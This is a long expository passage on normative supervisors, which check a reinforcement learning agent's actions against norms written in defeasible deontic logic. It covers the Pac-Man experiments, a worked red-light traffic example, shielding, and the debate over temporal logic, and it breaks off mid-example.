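# Normative supervisors: filtering the actions of reinforcement learning agents with defeasible deontic logic

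## Learned policies, norms and the idea of an external check

A normative supervisor is software that checks the actions of a learning agent against a written set of norms. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Before the agent acts, the supervisor uses formal logic to work out which of the available actions would break a norm, and removes them. The agent then takes whichever remaining action it rates highest. If every action would break some norm, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues proposed the device in 2021 in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They worked at TU Wien in Vienna and at Data61, part of the Australian research agency CSIRO, and tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man.

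The proposal combines machine learning with deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, prohibition and permission. The two subjects had little to do with each other before.

### How a reinforcement learning agent chooses

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, and chooses from a set of actions. The action leads to a new state, often with an element of chance, and yields a reward, a number that can be negative. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions available in each, the reward function, and the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

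A policy is a function that determines which action the agent takes in each state. Training aims to find the policy with the greatest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

Neufeld and colleagues used a method called Q-learning. It estimates a Q-value, written Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s: the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Once the estimates are good, the policy is simple. In every state, take the action with the highest Q-value. The estimates start out arbitrary, and each move during training corrects one of them:

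$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose a delivery robot stands at the edge of a lawn. Its Q-values are 8 for crossing the lawn, 5 for taking the path around it and 1 for waiting, so it crosses. It receives a reward of 1 for getting closer to the door, and the best action in its new position has a Q-value of 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the new estimate for crossing is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is 2 more than the old one. With a learning rate α of 0.5, the robot raises the Q-value for crossing by half that difference, to 9. If the robot always chose the action with the highest Q-value, it might never try the path and correct a bad first estimate of it, so during training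 it sometimes picks a random action.

A table of Q-values becomes unmanageable when there are many states, so the Pac-Man agent computes them as a weighted sum of a few features of the situation, such as the distance to the nearest food. Training adjusts the weights. With either method, what the agent learns is stored as numbers. If it keeps off the lawn, it does so because stepping on the lawn has a lower Q-value than another action, and the Q-values don't show whether the lawn is forbidden or just muddy.

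### Kinds of norm

The supervisor enforces a set of norms, called the norm base, which is kept separate from the policy. Neufeld's dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), does not distinguish between ethical, legal and social norms, on the grounds that the same reasoning applies to all of them. The important distinction is between regulative and constitutive norms.

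A regulative norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, and it usually has a condition, as in "at night, you must lock the door." A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so the notion of obligation covers both. Permission can be weak or strong. An action is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it. A strong permission explicitly makes an exception to a prohibition, as when traffic law forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but allows them to turn right if it is safe.

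A constitutive norm states that one thing counts as another in a given context. For example, driving at 65 kilometres an hour counts as speeding on some roads. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example of taking an item from a shop without paying, which counts as stealing unless the person is the shop's manager. Such norms connect what an agent can observe, such as a speed or an unpaid item, with the more abstract terms people use in rules. They also help to explain the rules. The order "Do not open file X" seems arbitrary without the norm that opening file X counts as violating a patient's privacy.

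A violation occurs when something is obligatory but is not the case. Neufeld checks each state-action pair for violations, one step at a time. This suits obligations that hold continuously, like wearing a helmet while cycling. It is less suited to obligations to get something done eventually, like doing the shopping, which the dissertation leaves aside. Permissions cannot be violated, because a person is free not to use them. Some violations can be identified only by using a constitutive norm. For example, opening file X breaks a privacy rule only if another norm connects opening that file to privacy.

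Norms also conflict. Some conflict directly, as when speeding is forbidden but a parent with a dying child in the car ought to speed. Others conflict only because they can't both be met, as when you are due at work and at your mother's birthday party at the same hour. People settle most such cases without much thought because they know which duty matters more, but a program needs a stated priority. Even then, every action available to it can break some norm, which Neufeld calls normative deadlock. A driver behind a broken-down lorry faces this if the law forbids both crossing the solid line and stopping on the road.

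People also write norms for when other norms are broken. A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force only when another obligation is violated. The encyclopedia entry *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example that if you have hurt her feelings, you should make amends. Logicians tend to prefer James Forrester's example from 1984, in which you ought not to murder, but if you do murder, you ought to do it gently. These obligations come in two types that call for different behaviour. Paying a library fine may fully settle the matter of a late book, so a reader who always pays could be late as often as she likes. Murder remains wrong however gently it is done, so the duty to be gentle should matter only when the duty not to murder has already been violated. An agent that treated the murder rule like the library rule would satisfy the conditional as written but badly misunderstand it.

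### Inside the reward or outside the policy

A designer can build a norm into the reward, so that the agent learns to comply while it learns its task, or leave the trained policy alone and enforce the norm from outside each time the agent acts.

When the supervisor appeared, the usual practice was to build norms into the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes the typical method as attaching a punishment to each pair of state and action that breaks a norm. Someone has to decide which pairs to punish and by how much, then include those values in the agent's training. A related approach learns norms from examples instead of using written ones. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) inferred a hidden constraint from demonstrations of good behaviour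 and trained one policy on it. They trained a second policy to maximise the game's reward, and a third component learned when to switch between the two.

Neufeld and colleagues objected in 2021 that rewards do not guarantee the desired behaviour, because the agent maximises a sum in which a penalty is only one term. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues made the point more sharply in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026), arguing that a reward can represent a norm only as a penalty, which a large enough gain will outweigh. A driver in enough of a hurry, for example, will speed past a camera and pay the fine. For norms that no gain should override, Baum and colleagues want the forbidden action made unavailable, as a supervisor does when it removes an action from the agent's options. Alcaraz objects on similar grounds to an earlier system that added moral judgements and task reward into one number,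 since this makes compliance a negotiable preference.

The argument is weaker in a small closed world, where a designer who knows that the agent can gain at most 200 points by violating a norm can set the penalty at 10,000. It is stronger when nobody can list in advance what the agent might gain from violations, or when training fails to detect some violations and so never penalizes them.

Another of the 2021 arguments was that norms are easier to change when they are kept outside the policy. If the norms are part of the reward, even a small revision means training the policy again from scratch, whereas an external norm base only needs a rule edited. In the lawn example, when a norm forbids crossing, the supervisor removes that action, rated 9, and the robot takes the path, rated 5, over waiting, rated 1. If the owner opens the lawn in summer, deleting the norm restores the old behaviour.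 The Q-values stay the same throughout.

Neufeld and colleagues also wanted reasoning that people could inspect. A learned policy cannot show why an action is compliant. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, remark that an agent trained on human feedback has no real justification beyond "it maximized the reward". The switching component of Noothigattu and colleagues reveals which of its two policies is in control at any moment. They count this as transparency, but it is limited because the policies themselves stay opaque. A logical derivation, by contrast, lists the facts and norms that led to the verdict, so a person who disagrees can find the step to dispute.

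The 2022 journal version, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, added that conflicts, exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations are hard for learned policies to capture. To punish exactly the right actions under the red-light rule, for example, a designer needs the prohibition, the exception for right turns, a norm that turning counts as proceeding, and some definition of "safe", such as one that treats moving within a metre of another object as unsafe. The designer must then work out what these imply for every state the car might be in. Neufeld judges it infeasible to list the violations by hand when the rulebook is complicated and the set of states is large. This is a good argument for including a reasoner in the system, but it does not settle where, because a reasoner could equally well compute the punishments during training, as it did in later work.

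The external check also has weaknesses. The supervisor can evaluate only the state description it receives, so if that description puts a pedestrian in the wrong place, it will reach the wrong answer even if its reasoning is correct. Someone must also write down the norms. And a policy trained without the norms may lead the agent into states where no available action complies with them, no matter how good the supervisor's logic is. Designers have nevertheless continued to separate the norms from the learned policy. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) again places symbolic moral reasoning in one module and the pursuit of goals in another.

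### Vegan and vegetarian Pac-Man

Most of the early experiments used a version of Pac-Man adapted from teaching software written at the University of California, Berkeley. Pac-Man moves through a maze on a 20-by-11 grid that holds 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. At each step, Pac-Man can go north, south, east or west, or stop. Each ghost keeps going until it reaches an intersection, then turns at random.

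| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each time step | −1 |
| Eating a food pellet | +10 |
| Eating a scared ghost | +200 |
| Eating the last food pellet, which wins the game | +500 |
| Colliding with a ghost that is not scared, which loses the game | −500 |

The maze also contains two power pellets. When Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and if he collides with a scared ghost, he eats it instead of losing the game. In the version of Noothigattu and colleagues, whose maze the later experiments copied, the effect lasts 40 frames and the scared ghosts move at half speed.

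The idea of forbidding Pac-Man to eat ghosts also comes from Noothigattu and colleagues. Neufeld and colleagues wrote it as an explicit norm and called the result vegan Pac-Man. Vegetarian Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost but may eat the orange one, "as it would be cheese", according to *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023). The vegan norm base contains a prohibition on eating ghosts and constitutive norms under which eating either the blue or the orange one counts as eating a ghost. Deleting the constitutive norm for the orange ghost gives vegetarian behaviour, and so does keeping all the norms and adding a strong permission to eat the orange ghost. The behaviour should be the same, but only the version with the permission requires the reasoner to handle an exception.

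Eating a ghost earns as many points as eating 20 food pellets. The highest possible score is 2,170 points, or 1,370 for a player who eats no ghosts. The 800-point difference comes from eating both ghosts after each of the two power pellets. The game is a useful test because an agent trained on the score alone learns to eat ghosts, which the norm forbids. In the 2022 article's baseline games, played without a supervisor, a policy whose features let it tell scared ghosts from ordinary ones averaged about 1,608 points and ate roughly 1.7 ghosts per game. A policy that could not tell them apart learned to avoid all ghosts, averaged about 1,208 points and ate fewer than one ghost in ten games. Both won about 90% of the time.

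The ghost-avoiding agent rarely eats ghosts even without a norm against it, so its good behaviour under a supervisor would prove little. The ghost-hunting agent is a better test, because each ghost it eats is a clear violation that is easy to count, and its score shows how many points it loses by complying. The ghosts' random movement makes the task somewhat harder, since an action may or may not lead to eating one. The task is otherwise easy because the supervisor receives the exact coordinates of Pac-Man and both ghosts. Neufeld accepts that games this simple may miss complications that would arise in practice.

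## Defeasible deontic logic and why it was chosen over temporal logic

Neufeld and colleagues built the supervisor on defeasible deontic logic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. A norm base that forbids eating ghosts but permits eating the orange one makes sense only if the permission limits the prohibition. In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when you add more, so the general ban would still apply to a ghost after you learn that it is orange.

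Standard deontic logic was unsuitable because an obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it, and because the logic can't handle strong permissions, conflicting obligations or contrary-to-duty obligations. Logicians have built many richer systems, but Neufeld notes that they tend to require a lot of computation and that few have a usable theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of rules. Defeasible deontic logic requires little computation and has a usable theorem prover. The project also had an expert in Guido Governatori, who had developed much of the logic and co-wrote the first supervisor paper. He had also written a much-cited argument against temporal logic, the obvious alternative.

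### Rules, defeaters and rankings

The supervisor's logic follows that of Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012). Its smallest unit is the literal, an elementary statement such as *red* ("the light is red") or its negation ¬*red*. The operator O turns a literal into an obligation, so O(*stop*) means that stopping is obligatory and O(¬*proceed*) means that proceeding is forbidden. O(*stop*) does not imply that the car stops, so O(*stop*) and ¬*stop* can both hold without contradiction. When both hold, the obligation is violated.

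Rules connect literals. Each has a list of conditions, all of which must hold, and a consequent. There are three kinds:

| Kind | Written | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | $a \rightarrow b$ | If a holds, b follows without exception |
| Defeasible rule | $a \Rightarrow b$ | If a holds, b follows unless a contrary rule blocks or outranks it |
| Defeater | $a \leadsto b$ | If a holds, the rule can block ¬b, but it never establishes b |

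A subscript O on the arrow marks a regulative rule, whose consequent is an obligation (or, for a defeater, a permission). A subscript C marks a constitutive rule, whose consequent is a plain fact. The superiority relation, written r > s, ranks rules that conflict. In Neufeld's version these pieces make up a defeasible theory with four parts,

$$D = \langle F, R_O, R_C, > \rangle$$

where F is the set of facts, R_O the regulative rules, R_C the constitutive rules and > the ranking. The last three hold the norm base. The facts change whenever the agent's situation does.

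Something is weakly permitted when the theory fails to prove that it is forbidden. Suppose one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park, another obliges them to enter in an emergency, and neither has priority. The logic is sceptical, so in an emergency it proves neither that an ambulance must enter nor that it must stay out. Entering and staying out are therefore both weakly permitted, which accurately reflects the rules but gives the driver little guidance.

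Writing a strong permission as an obligation rule can give the wrong result. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign permits them. If a designer writes the exception as an obligation rule and ranks it above the ban, the logic concludes that drivers *must* make a U-turn wherever they see the sign. A defeater instead blocks the ban without establishing a conclusion of its own. Governatori and colleagues also offer permissive rules, written with the arrow $\Rightarrow_P$. These have much the same effect but yield an explicit conclusion P(p), "p is permitted", that can serve as a condition in other rules.

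Obligations can be conditions too, and this is how the logic handles contrary-to-duty obligations. Take a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days and otherwise owes 5% interest:

$$\mathit{invoice} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{pay} \qquad\qquad O(\mathit{pay}),\ \neg\mathit{pay} \Rightarrow_O \mathit{interest}$$

A customer has a duty to pay interest only if she was obliged to pay on time and did not. Under this formalization, a customer who pays late has still violated a norm, even if she pays the interest. Governatori and colleagues think a contract should treat her as compliant, so they add an operator that links a duty to its compensation in a single rule. Paying the interest then compensates for the delay. Neufeld's definitions leave the operator out, which suits a case like murder, where nothing compensates for the violation.

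### Proving an obligation

Write $+\partial_O\,p$ for "the theory defeasibly proves that p is obligatory". Let R_O[p] be the regulative rules with consequent p, and let the superscript *sd* restrict a set to strict and defeasible rules, leaving out defeaters. A rule is applicable if the theory proves all its conditions, and discarded if one of them fails. Neufeld and colleagues give the proof condition in this form:

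$$
\begin{aligned}
&D \vdash +\partial_O\,p \ \text{ requires that}\\
&(1)\ \exists r \in R_O^{sd}[p] \text{ that is applicable, and}\\
&(2)\ \forall s \in R_O[\neg p], \text{ either}\\
&\quad (a)\ s \text{ is discarded, or}\\
&\quad (b)\ s \in R^{sd} \text{ and } \exists t \in R_O[p] \text{ that is applicable, with } t > s, \text{ or}\\
&\quad (c)\ s \text{ is a defeater and } \exists t \in R_O^{sd}[p] \text{ that is applicable, with } t > s
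\end{aligned}
$$

A proof of an obligation is an argument in three phases: finding an applicable rule for the obligation, listing every rule for the opposite, and rebutting each of those opposing rules, either by showing that one of its conditions fails or by producing an applicable rule that outranks it.

The rule that rebuts an opposing rule need not be the one that first supported the conclusion. Suppose two rules oblige a driver to stop and two oblige her to keep moving. She is obliged to stop as long as each rule for moving is overridden by some rule for stopping, even if neither stopping rule overrides both. Clause (c) is stricter than (b) because permissions don't conflict with one another. A driver can be permitted to turn and also permitted not to, so only an obligation can override a permission.

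The dissertation's fuller definition adds that whatever follows from facts and strict rules alone counts as proved, and that no defeasible rule can establish the opposite.

### The red light, step by step

The red-light rule comes from *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, which states it in words. It can be written as the following theory, where *near* means that the turn would bring the car within a metre of something.

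| Label | Rule | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | $\mathit{red} \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{proceed}$ | Proceeding at a red light is forbidden |
| r2 | $O(\neg\mathit{proceed}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{right}$ | Turning right counts as proceeding |
| r3 | $O(\neg\mathit{proceed}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{straight}$ | Driving straight on counts as proceeding |
| r4 | $\mathit{red},\ \mathit{safe} \leadsto_O \mathit{right}$ | Turning right at a red light is permitted if safe |
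| r5 | $\mathit{near} \rightarrow_C \neg\mathit{safe}$ | Moving within a metre of an object is unsafe |
| r6 | $\Rightarrow_C \mathit{safe}$ | A turn is safe unless something shows otherwise |

As in the Pac-Man norm base, rules r2 and r3 apply a prohibition on an abstract action to a concrete action that counts as it. Rule r6 is an addition to the traffic rule as described, which provides a way to conclude that a turn is unsafe but no way to conclude that it is safe. Without some such default, the permission could never apply.

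Suppose first that the light is red and nothing is nearby, so the only fact is *red*. Rule r6 has no conditions, so it applies. The only rule against it, r5, requires *near* and so does not apply, and the theory proves *safe*. Rule r1 applies because the light is red, and since no rule has *proceed* as its consequent, the theory also proves O(¬*proceed*). Rule r2, which would forbid the right turn, then applies, but it conflicts with r4, whose two conditions both hold. No rule outranks r4, so r2's prohibition fails and the car may turn right. The car may not drive straight on, because r3 applies and no rule conflicts with it.

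If a cyclist is half a metre from the path of the turn, the facts are *red* and *near*. Strict rule r5 proves ¬*safe*, overriding the default r6. The permission r4 no longer applies because one of its conditions fails. O(¬*proceed*) still holds, and r2 applies, now unopposed. The theory therefore proves O(¬*right*), and the car has to wait.

Small differences in the rules can reverse the verdict, and two choices in this encoding deserve suspicion. The first is r6, which treats a cyclist whom the sensors miss as absent. A more careful designer would delete r6 and require positive evidence that the way is clear. The second is how r2 handles "counts as". Suppose someone replaced r2 with the more natural-looking $\mathit{right} \rightarrow_C \mathit{proceed}$, which derives one fact from another, and tested for violations by looking for an obligation together with its breach. A safe right turn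 would then be flagged as a violation, because the car proceeds while O(¬*proceed*) is in force. The permission in r4 concerns turning right and would not lift the ban on proceeding. To repair this, the designer would have to permit *proceed* when the car is turning right and the turn is safe.

### What SPINdle computes

The supervisor hands its theories to SPINdle, a theorem prover that Lam and Governatori described in 2009. SPINdle returns the literals in the theory, each with tags that give its status:

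| Tag | Meaning | In the red-light theory |
|---|---|---|
| $+\Delta$ | Follows from facts and strict rules alone | $+\Delta_C\,\neg\mathit{safe}$, with the cyclist |
| $-\Delta$ | Does not follow from facts and strict rules alone | $-\Delta_O\,\neg\mathit{right}$, in both cases |
| $+\partial$ | Holds defeasibly | $+\partial_O\,\neg\mathit{right}$, with the cyclist |
| $-\partial$ | Fails even defeasibly | $-\partial_O\,\neg\mathit{right}$, without the cyclist |

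To check whether the car may turn right, the supervisor looks for $+\partial_O\,\neg\mathit{right}$. If it finds $-\partial_O\,\neg\mathit{right}$ instead, the turn is at least weakly permitted. The tag is the same whether an explicit permission lifted a ban or there was never a ban. SPINdle's log can be used to tell these cases apart, since it records whether each rule was applicable, discarded or defeated.

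Governatori and colleagues proved that an algorithm can compute all the defeasible conclusions of a theory in time proportional to its size, which they define as the number of occurrences of literals plus the number of rules. Once the algorithm has settled a literal, it removes that literal from the conditions of the remaining rules, deletes any rule whose conditions have failed, and looks for the next literal it can settle. It can remove each occurrence only once, so the total work cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the theory's size.

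This is an unusually good result for a logic that handles exceptions, but it applies to the theory as fully written out. The language has no variables that stand for "any object", so a norm about every vehicle on the road needs a copy for each vehicle, and the theory grows with the number of objects in the scene.

### Shielding

Before the normative supervisor appeared, researchers in safe reinforcement learning could already keep an agent from taking forbidden actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a requirement written in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of states, called a path or run. X p means that p holds in the next state, F p that p holds eventually, G p that p always holds, and p U q that p holds until q does. Shielding uses safety formulas, which require that something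 bad never happens, such as "the water in the tank never falls below one litre" or "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

A program translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and enters an unsafe state if the run breaks the requirement. The designer also supplies a rough model of the environment, which may leave out most of the detail but must allow for everything the real environment might do. The program uses the automaton and the model to build a game between agent and environment, which the agent loses if the play ever reaches an unsafe state. It then computes the winning region, the set of positions from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent inside that region. It can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or replace the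 agent's choice if it is unsafe.

A shield can prevent a violation well before it would occur by keeping the agent inside the winning region. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. The shield slows it in time because the positions from which braking would come too late lie outside the winning region. A normative supervisor that judges one action at a time cannot anticipate violations in this way. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni concede in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their supervisor stops the agent from planning ahead and that running a theorem prover during operation slows it down.

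The shield's advantage depends on computation done beforehand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the procedure to three steps in a Python training script. In one test world, a slippery path beside lava, the requirement concerns the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava. The program generates the model of the environment automatically, but it still computes the shield once, before training. Changing the norms therefore requires a new shield, whereas a supervisor can read the new norm base at the next step. In their 2022 journal article, Neufeld and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring a supervisor, and the other is that they consider LTL the wrong language for norms.

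### Can temporal logic express a norm?

*Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of research on checking business processes against regulations, found that linear temporal logic (LTL) seems to be the most popular language for writing compliance rules, and that researchers still dispute whether it is appropriate for this use.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, objected that an obligation differs from other constraints because people can violate it without breaking the system it belongs to, and can also make amends. His test case is a fictional privacy act with three sections, modelled on Australian law. The first forbids collecting personal information without a court order. The second makes it a defence to destroy illegally collected personal information before looking at it. The third forbids collecting medical information unless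 the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

If a company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread, it has a defence for collecting the personal information. But it was never *permitted* to collect that information, so it had no right to collect the medical information either, and that violation stands. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed.

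To write the act in LTL, he first tried the obvious translation. With A for collecting personal information, the ban becomes G ¬A, "A never happens". Permission is the counterpart of prohibition, so it becomes F A, "A happens eventually". This goes wrong at once. A duty that arises from breaking the ban would have the condition (G ¬A) ∧ A, which means that A never happens and is happening now. No run can satisfy it, so the duty never arises. Governatori therefore introduced a special operator for compensation and wrote the exceptions into the conditions of the rules. The company's conduct then satisfied every formula, including the medical violation. One formula shows why. With D for collecting medical information, it reads

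$$G\,\neg A \rightarrow G\,\neg D$$

The formula is meant to forbid D whenever A is forbidden, but it requires only that D never happens if A never happens. Once the company has collected the personal information (A), the formula imposes no requirement.

Defeasible deontic logic gives the same answer as the lawyers. Without a court order, the rule permitting A does not apply. The rule permitting D requires A to be permitted, so it doesn't apply either. D is therefore still forbidden, and since D is a fact, the theory contains a violation. Destroying the personal data compensates for A but does not affect the violation of the ban on D.

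Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lay in the translation. Nobody should have expected "permitted" to mean "will eventually happen". They left obligations and permissions out of the formulas and described the runs themselves. With C for a court order and B for destroying the data, the violating runs are those that satisfy

$$F\,\big(\neg C \wedge (D \vee (A \wedge \neg F\,B))\big)$$

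The first formula picks out the violations, which are runs where at some point there is no court order and the company either collects medical data or collects personal data that it never destroys. A second formula picks out the fully compliant runs, and a third picks out the weakly compliant ones, in which the company made amends for every breach. Every run falls under exactly one of the three, and the troublesome run is classed as a violation. Their formula accepts destruction of the data at any time in the future, and they admit that a real law would set a deadline, but this is easy to fix.

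Governatori anticipated this reply. He conceded that he had refuted only one formalisation, not LTL itself, and that one could list the lawful runs and write formulas to fit them. He thought this would be useless, because people would first have to work out which norms apply and which runs violate them. The two sides therefore agree more than the titles of their papers suggest, since both accept that LTL can describe the result of normative reasoning. They differ because Governatori wanted a logic for doing the reasoning itself.

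Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni asked whether an LTL formula O(p, q) could represent "p is obligatory when q" and be true of exactly the runs that comply. If such a formula existed, it would be true of a run that complies with the obligation. Its negation would represent "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so the same run would comply with it, and the negation would also have to be true. A formula and its negation cannot both be true of the same run, so no such formula exists.

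The proof is valid but carries less weight against LTL than it may seem to. It involves no temporal operators. It would rule out the same kind of representation in any logic with ordinary negation, because complying with a norm is a different thing from a sentence being true. It also depends on holding the negated formula to the same standard as the original. Someone who only wants to pick out the runs that comply with an obligation can use

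$$G\,(q \rightarrow p)$$

which does so exactly, as the three of them go on to say. Defeasible deontic logic avoids the problem by keeping the two matters apart: it derives what is obligatory, and checking whether the agent complied is a further step.

### How far the objection reaches

Exceptions turn out to be manageable. Provided the agent's actions are among the propositions, the whole red-light example fits into one LTL formula:

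$$G\,(\mathit{red} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{straight}) \ \wedge\ G\,(\mathit{red} \wedge \mathit{near} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{right})$$

The temporal logic formula allows and forbids the same moves as the six rules. Conflicts between duties can be handled similarly. If a duty to do p when q holds outranks a duty to avoid p when r holds, the designer restricts the weaker duty to cases where r holds and q does not. But someone must settle every exception and priority before writing the formula. If the city decides that icy roads also make a turn unsafe, updating the defeasible theory takes one short rule, while updating the formula requires finding every place where safety made a difference. This is trivial for one traffic rule, but for a whole traffic code it is where errors would arise.

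Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni automated the reasoning that Governatori complained people would have to do first, although their method uses his own defeasible deontic logic to do it. Their algorithm goes through every combination of the labels that can describe a state, uses the logic's prover to check whether each combination involves a violation, and writes an LTL formula that rules out those that do. For norms about states, they proved that the formula is true of exactly the compliant runs. The number of combinations doubles with each label, so ten labels need 1,024 checks and thirty need more than a billion, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

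They tested it on their own game, in which a merchant crosses a forest, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market on the far side. One norm base, which made the merchant environmentally friendly, forbade deforestation and counted picking up wood as deforestation, but included a strong permission to pick up wood if the merchant carried none. A harder version extended the ban to felling trees and made one permission depend on another, as in the privacy act. Both times, the best path under the LTL formula matched the supervisor's path. The paradox that started the dispute evidently does not prevent an LTL formula from describing that behaviour.

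Norms about actions were hard to express because the labels described only states. The algorithm had to represent "fell a tree" as a change from a state with a tree in the merchant's cell to one with wood in it. A merchant who walks from a cell with a tree into a cell where wood already lies makes the same change, so the formula would also forbid that harmless move. This is a weakness of the labels rather than of temporal logic, since the runs that Alshiekh and colleagues reason about include the agent's actions as well as its observations.

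Contrary-to-duty obligations are a more serious problem. In the gentle-murder example, a formula for full compliance requires that nobody ever kills, so the duty to kill gently if one kills has no effect. A formula for weak compliance is satisfied by any run in which every killing is gentle, so the ban on killing has no effect. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni proved that one of the two duties is lost in this way under fairly general conditions. Weak compliance may be adequate for the privacy act, where destroying the data is supposed to remedy the violation, but it is absurd for murder.

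The pacifist merchant, for example, must keep out of dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it must negotiate with the bandits by handing over its goods. Every route out of its home area leads through a dangerous area, so under the formula for full compliance it can never leave home. Under the formula for weak compliance, its best path runs through both dangerous areas, although it could have avoided one of them. The supervisor produced the intended behaviour. The comparison is a little uneven, since the shielding software was unfinished and the researchers picked the best paths under the formulas by hand, but the formulas would permit the same paths whatever method was used to find the best ones.

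The problem remains if the formulas are ranked so that the agent aims for full compliance and settles for weak compliance only when it must, which is similar to what Neufeld and colleagues suggest as future work. A ranking of whole runs is too coarse. Once the merchant has passed through the area it cannot avoid, full compliance is impossible for the rest of the journey, and a detour through the other area does not lower its rank. The agent needs a reason to avoid each further violation, so the method has to add violations up.

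Temporal logic can also help with that if its formulas only describe violations and something else weighs them. A designer can encode the conditions under which each norm is violated and penalise the agent every time they occur, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan did in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), using a variant of LTL for finite runs. The merchant would then be penalised once for the danger it cannot avoid and again for the danger it can, and the second penalty would give it a reason to go around the avoidable danger.

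## How the supervisor turns a state and a norm into a list of allowed actions

Defeasible deontic logic works with literals and rules, whereas a trained Pac-Man agent works with coordinates and Q-values. Much of the supervisor's work is translating between the two. Neufeld and colleagues placed it inside the agent's control loop, the cycle that the program repeats for every move. A localisation module works out where everything is and which moves the walls allow, and the policy picks a move. The supervisor sits between them, so one decision goes like this:

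1. The localisation module passes on the current state and the list of possible actions.
2. The front-end translator writes the state as facts.
3. The back-end translator writes the norm base as rules.
4. SPINdle derives conclusions from the facts and rules.
5. A parser reads the conclusions and deletes forbidden actions from the list.
6. The policy picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

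Neufeld's dissertation writes the supervised policy like the ordinary one, except that it chooses from a filtered set of actions:

$$\pi_N(s) \in \operatorname{argmax}_{a \in A_N(s)} Q(s,a)$$

N stands for the norms, and A_N(s) contains the compliant actions. If there are none, a separate procedure fills A_N(s) with the least bad actions. Neufeld chose to intervene in the list of actions as the most direct place, though a designer could also intervene elsewhere, such as in the reward signal during training or the agent's observations. This way, the supervisor needs no model of the environment beyond what the norms contain, and it could work with agents that do not learn.

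### From the game to facts

The Pac-Man supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and the available actions. The front-end translator turns the positions into literals such as $\mathit{pacman}_{2,3}$, which means that Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and adds a literal for each scared ghost. It leaves out the walls, because the localisation module has already dealt with them. It also leaves out the pellets, because no norm mentions them, but this omission later caused a failure.

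Some environments, such as the merchant's forest, already come with labels. There the translator turns each label that is true of the state into a fact and each label that is not into a negated fact. This is convenient, but if a sensor fails to detect a danger, the theory contains an explicit statement that there is no danger.

### From "do not eat ghosts" to "do not go north"

The back-end translator has a standard form for most kinds of norm:

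| Norm | Translation |
|---|---|
| When q holds, p is obligatory | $q \Rightarrow_O p$ |
| When q holds, p is forbidden | $q \Rightarrow_O \neg p$ |
| When q holds, p is permitted as an exception | $q \Rightarrow_P p$ and $P(p) \leadsto_O p$ |
| In context c, fact x counts as y | $c,\ x \rightarrow_C y$ |
| Norm r outranks norm s | $r > s$ |

A permission needs two rules. One supplies a conclusion that other rules can use, and the other blocks the prohibition. Neufeld writes obligations and prohibitions as defeasible rules even when they have no exceptions, so that a designer can add an exception later without rewriting the original rule.

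The vegan norm is $\Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{eat}$, a prohibition with no conditions. Eating is not one of Pac-Man's five actions, so someone who knows the game has to specify when a move counts as eating a ghost. It does when the ghost is scared and ends up in the same cell as Pac-Man.

Whether they do depends partly on where the ghost goes next, which Pac-Man cannot know. Neufeld and colleagues therefore adopted a "cautious" reading, under which an action that could reasonably lead to a violation counts as one. Pac-Man must not enter a cell if a scared ghost is already there or could step into it. Since each action takes him to a different cell, the norm base needs five versions of "in range", one for each action. If Pac-Man is at (2,3), going north takes him to (2,4). A ghost at (2,5) is one step from that cell, which gives the rule

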